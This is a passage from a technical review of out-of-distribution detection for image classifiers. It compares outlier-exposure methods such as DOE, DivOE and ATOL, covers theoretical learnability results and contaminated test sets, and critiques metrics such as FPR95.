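The ImageNet gain is uneven. FPR95 fell from 66.38% to 34.67% on textures and from 78.31% to 55.87% on plants, but rose slightly on one of the two scene sets, from 80.10% to 80.94%. When a CIFAR-10 classifier was shown CIFAR-100 images, a near-OOD test, FPR95 fell from 53.55% to 41.55%, but the detector still accepted about two in five of the unfamiliar images. Regmi (2024), in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, argues that research has concentrated on relatively easy cases and neglected near-OOD data.

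It is less clear how much the search for the worst perturbation contributes. When Wang and colleagues perturbed the weights with uniform random noise instead, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 32.50%. Random noise therefore achieves about two thirds of DOE's gain over the headline 45.68% for outlier exposure. If the noise version also used the largest logit, the fair baseline is 35.95% and the share falls to a third. A longer search hardly helped, as FPR95 stayed between 24.5% and 26.8% with anything from one to ten gradient steps.

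DOE's update also resembles sharpness-aware minimisation, the technique that kept the watermark's loss low under small changes. Some of DOE's benefit may come from making the weights robust to perturbation, even if the perturbations don't correspond to useful new outliers.

### Moving the outliers themselves

DivOE works on the images directly. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, take half of each batch of outliers and change their pixels in five steps:

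$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell_{\text{OE}}(x^{(t)})\big)\Big)$$

Each step applies the sign rule from watermarking in the opposite direction, to raise the loss. The classifier becomes more confident about the outlier, which brings the outlier closer to the boundary with the in-distribution (ID) classes. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps the image within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original. Training then uses both the altered and untouched halves.

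The small limit on pixel changes makes it more plausible that the results are still outliers, since a slightly altered photograph of a teapot still shows a teapot. It also means that DivOE can't supply a new kind of object. Zhu and colleagues support the method with a theorem about two Gaussian clouds and a linear classifier. The theorem explains why outliers closer to the boundary would help, but it assumes that the altered outliers lie there and doesn't prove that the pixel changes move them closer.

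The method needs some outliers to be left unaltered. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, ordinary outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 27.67%. Altering a tenth of the outliers lowered it to 23.54%, and altering half lowered it to 24.80%. Altering all of them, which left the classifier no ordinary outliers to train on, raised it to 43.18%.

As with DOE, part of DivOE's gain is possible without the search. Adding random pixel noise to half the outliers gave 26.16%, achieving about half of DivOE's improvement. Changing the outliers in the opposite direction, which makes them easier, gave 27.36%, almost no improvement. The direction of the change matters, although the differences are small.

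### Two papers, two baselines

Zhu and colleagues also reran DOE, with a result on CIFAR-100 that contradicts the earlier paper:

| Method | FPR95 | AUROC | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 27.67% | 91.89% | 75.41% |
| DOE | 30.69% | 93.13% | 71.41% |
| DivOE | 24.80% | 92.91% | 75.24% |
| DOE and DivOE | 20.26% | 95.41% | 71.43% |

Here DOE has a worse FPR95 than OE, the method it was meant to improve, and it lowers classification accuracy by four points, compared with less than one point in the DOE paper. DOE does have a higher AUROC than either OE or DivOE, and on CIFAR-10 its FPR95 is 7.39%, better than OE's 13.76% and DivOE's 11.66%. On ImageNet its FPR95 is again worse than OE's, at 65.90% against 61.91%, and combining DOE with DivOE gives 64.23%, which is still worse than OE alone.

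Tongliang Liu and Han co-authored both papers, and both teams fine-tuned the same type of network for ten epochs with Tiny ImageNet as the outliers for CIFAR. Yet OE's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 is 45.68% in one paper and 27.67% in the other.

Part of the difference comes from the test sets. Zhu and colleagues replaced the house numbers, on which OE had done badly, with a resized set of scenes on which its FPR95 was 0.04%. But OE's results also differ on test sets the two papers share. Its FPR95 on iSUN is 48.40% in the DOE paper and 0.07% in the DivOE paper, while on textures and Places365 it is higher in the DivOE paper. Over the four shared sets, OE averages 43.3% in the DOE paper and 34.0% in the DivOE paper.

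So better tuning of OE can't be the whole explanation. The classifier in the second paper may have learned to recognise traces of image resizing, which would help with iSUN and the resized scenes but not with textures. The training settings also differed. DOE started from a learning rate of 0.01 in its own paper, while Zhu and colleagues started from 0.001. They describe DOE as sensitive to how its perturbation is tuned, which fits the original results for different perturbation strengths.

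They also dispute the original account of why DOE works. They say DOE trains on the same outliers under different weights and "does not change the outliers". The identity makes both descriptions correct for a single layer. The published figures don't settle even whether DOE improves on ordinary OE, so a developer choosing between the methods would have to compare them on their own system.

### Outliers from a generator

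Both methods start from a collection of real outliers. ATOL, which Zheng, Wang and colleagues introduce in *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources*, instead uses an image generator, a network that turns a random vector into a picture. Such generators usually learn from ID images, so a supposed outlier may show a horse when "horse" is one of the classes. Earlier methods tried to pick out the generated images that were safe to use, but ATOL sets up an artificial detection task in which it doesn't matter much what the images show.

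The method first divides the space of random vectors into two regions. For a classifier with ten classes, it places ten Gaussian clouds in that space, one per class. Vectors from the dense parts of the clouds produce "auxiliary ID" images, which are labeled with their cloud's class. Vectors from the rest of a surrounding region produce "auxiliary OOD" images.

Separate vectors could still produce similar images. ATOL therefore adjusts the generator so that the distance between two images correlates more strongly with the distance between their vectors. A generator that preserved distances perfectly would keep the two sets of images apart. A high correlation makes overlap less likely but doesn't rule it out.

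The classifier then learns to classify both the real and the auxiliary ID images while giving near-uniform predictions on the auxiliary outliers. At the same time, an alignment loss pulls the features of each auxiliary ID image towards those of real images with the same label and away from those of other classes.

The alignment connects the artificial task to the real one. If auxiliary and real ID images have the same features, a classifier that separates auxiliary outliers from auxiliary ID images must also separate those outliers from real ID images. Zheng and colleagues prove a version of this argument. It assumes that the classifier can separate the auxiliary images, and for a convincing picture of a horse it could probably do so only by detecting traces of the generator. The argument also doesn't establish that a real outlier will have features like those of the auxiliary ones.

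ATOL's FPR95 was 14.66% on CIFAR-10, 55.22% on CIFAR-100 and 51.80% on ImageNet, compared with 26.68%, 70.73% and 72.50% for the best earlier generator-based methods tested. Its ImageNet figure is also lower than the DOE paper's figures for two methods trained on real outliers, OE (73.80%) and DOE (59.83%). The DOE paper used the same type of network and the same four test sets. On CIFAR-100, methods trained on real outliers did better than ATOL.

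Zheng and colleagues removed the components one at a time and measured FPR95:

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 14.54% | 55.06% |
| Without alignment | 22.29% | 74.20% |
| Without distance preservation | 41.13% | 82.80% |
| Without separate regions | 87.64% | 92.90% |

When the two regions overlap, the detector does little better than chance. This supports the reasoning behind the method, because the same kind of vector then appears under both labels.

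Even with a generator whose weights were random, ATOL achieved an FPR95 of 20.78% on CIFAR-10 and 65.69% on CIFAR-100, better than all the earlier generator-based methods. Much of the benefit evidently doesn't depend on realistic images. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that noise-distorted images taught a classifier little about other outliers, so the structure of ATOL's task seems to matter. Realism still helps, since FPR95 fell to 8.61% and 36.72% with BigGAN, a much stronger generator.

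The claim that ATOL needs no real outliers depends on how Zheng and colleagues chose its settings. They used OOD detection performance on "validation datasets", but don't identify the outliers in those datasets in the main text. For DOE, Wang and colleagues drew the validation data from the ID and surrogate sets, but ATOL has no surrogate set of real images. Tuning on validation outliers is common, and Regmi (2026) also does it, following the OpenOOD benchmark. If ATOL's validation outliers were real photographs, the method does need some real outliers, though probably far fewer than OE. If they also resembled the test outliers, ATOL's FPR95 on new kinds of outliers would probably be higher than reported.

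## Do the results show that a model knows what it does not know?

Experiments on OOD detection can support three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a score tends to be higher on one set of images than on another, which is all that FPR95 and AUROC measure. A stronger claim is that the detector will also work on outliers that nobody anticipated. The strongest is that the model represents its own ignorance, meaning that something inside it tracks whether an input is unfamiliar, rather than only how hard it is to classify.

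Researchers often go beyond the weakest claim, that scores separate particular image sets. In *Unleashing Mask*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) write that a trained model has an "intrinsic" detection capability, which later training covers up and their method can "excavate". But they measure this capability by FPR95 and AUROC, which show only how well scores separate the image sets tested. In *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a paper from Han's group without Tongliang Liu, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023) aim for detection that stays effective "when facing unseen data". Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) use the language of self-knowledge in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, where they say models should identify inputs that the models "don't know".

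### A capability lost in training

Zhu and colleagues measured how well the energy score detected OOD inputs as they trained a classifier on CIFAR-10. Detection was better around epoch 60 than at epoch 100. The loss on ID test images was still falling during that time, so the decline isn't ordinary overfitting, in which a model gets worse at its own task on new images. They found a similar pattern with other network designs and learning-rate schedules, and on CIFAR-100.

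Their explanation is that the network memorises atypical training images. By epoch 60 it classifies the typical ones correctly, and the images it still gets wrong tend to look unusual for their class. Later training fits those too. To fit a cat in an odd pose against an odd background, for example, the network may have to treat unusual features, which some outliers share, as evidence for "cat". Predictions on outliers do become more confident after epoch 60, and the two sets of scores overlap more. Zhu and colleagues call memorisation "one possible attribution", which seems about as strong a claim as this evidence supports.

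Their method, Unleashing Mask (UM), tries to make the network forget the atypical images. It first switches off a small random share of the trained network's weights, roughly 0.5% to 3%. Atypical images are more sensitive to this damage, so the damaged network tends to misclassify them first. Its average loss on the training images, $b$, becomes the target for the undamaged network $f$:

$$\min_f\ |\ell(f) - b| + b$$

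The training loss $\ell(f)$ starts close to zero. If $b$ is 0.1, training raises the loss to about 0.1 and lowers it again if it overshoots. The final $b$ is a constant and has no effect. The method relies on the network forgetting the atypical images first as the average loss rises, and it never identifies which images those are.

A variant called UMAP keeps the weights unchanged and learns a second mask that selects which of them to use. The masked network detects out-of-distribution inputs and the full network still classifies, so accuracy stays the same.

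| Classifier trained on | Method | FPR95 | AUROC | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | energy score | 42.69% | 92.07% | 94.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | energy and UM | 33.29% | 93.73% | 92.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | energy and UMAP | 30.71% | 93.97% | 94.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | energy score | 78.46% | 76.29% | 74.86% |
| CIFAR-100 | energy and UM | 74.05% | 76.22% | 64.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | energy and UMAP | 72.21% | 75.57% | 74.86% |

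The CIFAR-10 gains are substantial. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 improves but AUROC falls slightly, so the scores don't separate in-distribution from OOD images any better overall. UM also lowers accuracy by ten points there. When Zhu and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 classifier on CIFAR-100 images, which are near-OOD, FPR95 was 54.62% with UM and 54.65% without it. A general ability to recognise unfamiliar classes should have improved that result too.

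It is also unclear whether the final network already had the ability or the method created it. UM changes the weights, so it could be adding something new. UMAP is better evidence that the ability was already there, because a subset of the original weights is enough for better detection. But choosing that subset from millions of weights is itself a powerful form of training, so it could also have created the ability.

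Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues give cleaner evidence in *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) that the usual score leaves some information unused. They averaged MCM's score over several layers of CLIP, without any training, and chose the layers using only unlabelled ID images. With ImageNet as the ID data, average FPR95 fell from 42.27% to 30.70% for one version of CLIP, but on one set of scenes FPR95 rose from 37.41% to 45.58%. The best layers also differed between ID datasets, so no fixed set of layers gave a general signal of unfamiliarity.

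### What can an algorithm learn without seeing the outliers?

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when detection can succeed if the algorithm trains only on in-distribution data. Tongliang Liu did not co-author this paper or its extended journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

In their framework, a domain $D$ consists of an ID distribution, an OOD distribution and the proportions in which test data mix them. An algorithm $A$ receives $n$ labelled ID examples, $S$, and returns a detector. Detection is learnable over a collection of domains if a single algorithm satisfies

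$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n)$$

for every domain in the collection, where $\epsilon(n)$ goes to zero as $n$ grows. $R_D(h)$ is the average loss of detector $h$ on the test mixture, and the infimum is the lowest loss possible with the available detectors $\mathcal{H}$.

If the collection includes every possible domain, detection is not learnable except in trivial cases, because ID and OOD data can overlap. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, with ID inputs spread evenly from 0 to 2 and OOD inputs from 1 to 3, so that an input between 1 and 2 could be either. If 10% of the test data are OOD, the best detector accepts inputs in that range as ID and has an error rate of 5%. If 90% are OOD, the best detector rejects them and has the same error rate. The training data are identical in both cases, so more ID data can't help in choosing between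 the two detectors, and the wrong choice has an error rate of 45%.

Fang and colleagues proved that detection can be unlearnable even when ID and OOD inputs never coincide, if there are infinitely many possible inputs and the detectors have limited complexity, as neural networks of a fixed size do. A finite training set leaves gaps, and an input in a gap may be ID in one domain and OOD in another. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened this result by showing that detection remains unlearnable with no limit on the detectors' complexity, and even if the number of examples the algorithm needs can vary from domain to domain. This disproved a conjecture of Fang and colleagues.

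Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection is learnable if every outlier is more than $\tau$ away from every possible ID input. Their proof uses a detector that accepts anything within $\tau$ of a training example and rejects everything else. This detector never accepts an outlier, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill the ID region. Fang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for nearest-neighbour detectors when the input space is closed and bounded. Near-OOD data may violate the distance assumption, and Fang and colleagues call the feasibility of detecting them an open question.

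Another positive result is that, when ID and OOD inputs don't overlap, large enough neural networks can learn detection if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, which allows about $10^{7398}$ images, and the training set has 50,000. A guarantee that relies only on finiteness is of no practical use at that scale.

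Fang and colleagues conclude that researchers should not expect a "universally working OOD detection algorithm". The theorems concern whether one algorithm can succeed on every domain in a collection, so they don't imply that detection must fail on photographs. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. But any guarantee about unseen outliers must assume something about what they are like.

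For outlier exposure, which these theorems don't cover, Wang and colleagues derive a bound that makes this assumption visible. Under certain conditions, the trained model $\hat w$ satisfies, with high probability,

$$R_D(\hat w) \le \min_w\big[R_I(w) + \alpha R_A(w)\big] + \alpha L\, W(D_O, D_A) + \text{sampling error}$$

$R_I$ and $R_A$ are the expected losses on ID data and on the training outliers, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the outlier loss. $W(D_O, D_A)$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the training outliers would have to move to match the real ones. $L$ limits how fast the outlier loss can change with distance. More training data reduces the sampling error but not the distance term.

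Their method, DAL, trains on the worst outlier distribution within a distance $\rho$ of the training outliers. On the CIFAR benchmarks, its average FPR95 was 2 to 13 points lower than outlier exposure's. But nobody can measure the distance to outliers that haven't appeared, so a developer can't tell whether $\rho$ is large enough. A large distance also doesn't mean that detection will fail, because the formula is only an upper bound.

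### Are the test outliers really outliers?

Some images in the standard tests aren't outliers. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the outlier sets commonly used with ImageNet and counted those that showed an object from any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, leaving out unclear cases. The share was 59.5% for Places, 25.6% for textures and 2.5% for the iNaturalist plants. Some outlier categories match an ImageNet class, as "hayfield" does with "hay". Other images happen to contain a familiar object, such as a plane in a photograph labelled "sky".

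Test images that contain ImageNet classes can penalise the better model. In one photograph of a flying fox, a strong network confidently recognised the oranges in the background, which are an ImageNet class, and the test counted that as an error. A weaker network classified the picture as a squirrel monkey with low confidence, and the test counted that as a correct rejection. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed such contaminated images, the false-positive rate fell by more than half in some cases.

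Their figures also change how NegLabel's results should be interpreted. Its FPR95 was below 36% on both of its scene sets, one of which was Places. If 59.5% of the Places images show an ID object, a detector that accepted 95% of those would have an FPR95 of at least 56.5%. To get below 36%, NegLabel must have rejected at least about two in five of the images that show an ID object. Whether that is a mistake depends on the application. A system that sorts photographs by their main subject should probably reject a sky with a small plane in it, but by Bitterwolf and colleagues' definition it should accept the image.

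They built a cleaner test set, NINCO, with 5,879 images from 64 classes, and checked every image by hand. Many of the eleven detection methods they tried didn't consistently beat maximum softmax, the oldest and simplest score. Newer papers also use NINCO, including *NegRefine* (2025), which tests a detector based on negative labels, and *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

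The CIFAR experiments have a related problem, because DOE and DivOE both use Tiny ImageNet as training outliers and some of its classes overlap with CIFAR's. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) removes 42 of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes because they match CIFAR-100 classes or are subtypes of them. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) counts 2,502 of Tiny ImageNet's 10,000 test images as in-distribution for CIFAR-100. Unless researchers filter out the shared classes, outlier exposure trains the classifier to give low-confidence predictions for some of the classes it is supposed to recognise.

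The larger ImageNet collection has the same problem. *Semantic Driven Energy based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports about 61,000 ImageNet images in categories shared with CIFAR-10 and 267,000 in categories shared with CIFAR-100. Zhu and colleagues chose the collection for their experiments combining UM with outlier exposure, partly because of "the absence of any overlap with the ID datasets".

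Standardised comparisons solve part of the problem. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) follows OpenOOD, a shared collection of test sets and protocols, and removes 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that duplicate CIFAR images and 1,305 far-OOD images that overlap with the ID categories. A common protocol would also make it easier to explain why two of the joint papers give such different results for outlier exposure on CIFAR-100. For ImageNet, though, OpenOOD classes outliers as near or far by how hard they are to detect, so good results on the far outliers partly reflect how that group was defined.

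A clean, shared test still covers only the outliers that someone chose to include. Mukhoti and colleagues call the usual pairings of datasets "relatively arbitrary" and see no guarantee that the results will generalise to the real world. Some pairings also leave little room for improvement. By 2022, a vision transformer had an AUROC of over 99.5% with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and house numbers as outliers. Mukhoti and colleagues generated artificial images that look like ID images but don't belong to an ID class, and leading detectors did consistently worse on them. But models that did better on the new images also tended to do better on the old benchmarks, which is some evidence that benchmark rankings carry over.

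### When outliers are rare

FPR95 can also make a detector sound more useful than it would be in practice. On CIFAR-10, the watermark for the energy score lowered FPR95 from 37.67% to 23.69%. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and that they resemble the test outliers:

| FPR95 | Outliers caught | False alarms | Share of flagged inputs that are OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.67% (no watermark) | 62 | 495 | 11% |
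| 23.69% (watermark) | 76 | 495 | 13% |
| 0% (no outliers accepted) | 100 | 495 | 17% |

The false alarms come from the threshold, which flags 5% of ID inputs, or 495 of 9,900, however well the detector handles outliers. To get fewer false alarms, a developer has to lower the threshold, but FPR95 doesn't measure how many more outliers the detector would then accept.

The watermarked detector could still be worth using if checking a flagged input takes little effort. Only about 0.25% of the inputs it accepts are outliers, compared with 1% of all inputs.

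### Uncertainty about the class

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to detecting outliers with any classifier trained only on ID classes. Maximum softmax measures how unsure the classifier is about which of its classes fits an input, whereas OOD detection requires determining whether any of them fits.

A classifier can be uncertain about an in-distribution image and confident about an outlier. A photograph of several objects, for example, may have more than one correct label, which makes the classifier's prediction uncertain. When Li and colleagues compared such ImageNet photographs with outliers, the AUROC was only about 60%. An outlier may also have the same features that distinguish one in-distribution class from the others. Li and colleagues trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs.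 Nothing in its training required it to tell dogs from cats, and a detector that measures distances between the network's features had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

Another example from Li and colleagues is weaker. They report that several scores do no better than chance on images of striped textures. Bitterwolf and colleagues had found that images in this category often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class. Unless Li and colleagues removed those images, some of the apparent errors are correct answers.

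Bayesian methods estimate one kind of ignorance, the model's uncertainty about its own parameters. But this uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulate, while outliers remain as common as before. In an experiment with three classes, detection got worse as the training set grew.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the network contains the information needed for detection. They trained a linear classifier on the network's features, using labelled examples of both ID images and outliers, which a real detector wouldn't have. With ImageNet and a difficult set of outliers, the classifier fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC, even with features from the largest model they tried, which was pretrained on internet-scale data. They call this shortfall irreducible for any detector that uses those features. That claim is too strong, because a linear classifier can draw only flat boundaries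 and a more flexible one might do better.

The real detectors did even worse. Much of the gap came from features that were irrelevant to the outliers being tested, and the relevant features differed between outlier sets. So a network can contain information that separates a given set of outliers, but the developer cannot find it without examples of them.

Training on outliers helps a model detect only similar outliers. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unseen" class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but often failed with hamsters and mice, which are more like keyboards and porcupines. Outlier exposure also lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of the familiar classes, which the classifier should still recognise.

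Even a perfect model of the ID data would not be enough. In another of their examples, ID inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and outliers follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Ranking inputs by their true ID density gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Treating lower numbers as more familiar gives 92.1%, but choosing that rule requires knowing on which side the outliers lie.

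The detectors can still be useful, because uncertainty about the class often accompanies unfamiliarity. Li and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. Their objection also applies less to NegLabel, because CLIP has learned about far more than the ID classes. But NegLabel flags a photograph of an oak because CLIP recognises oaks, not because CLIP represents them as unfamiliar.
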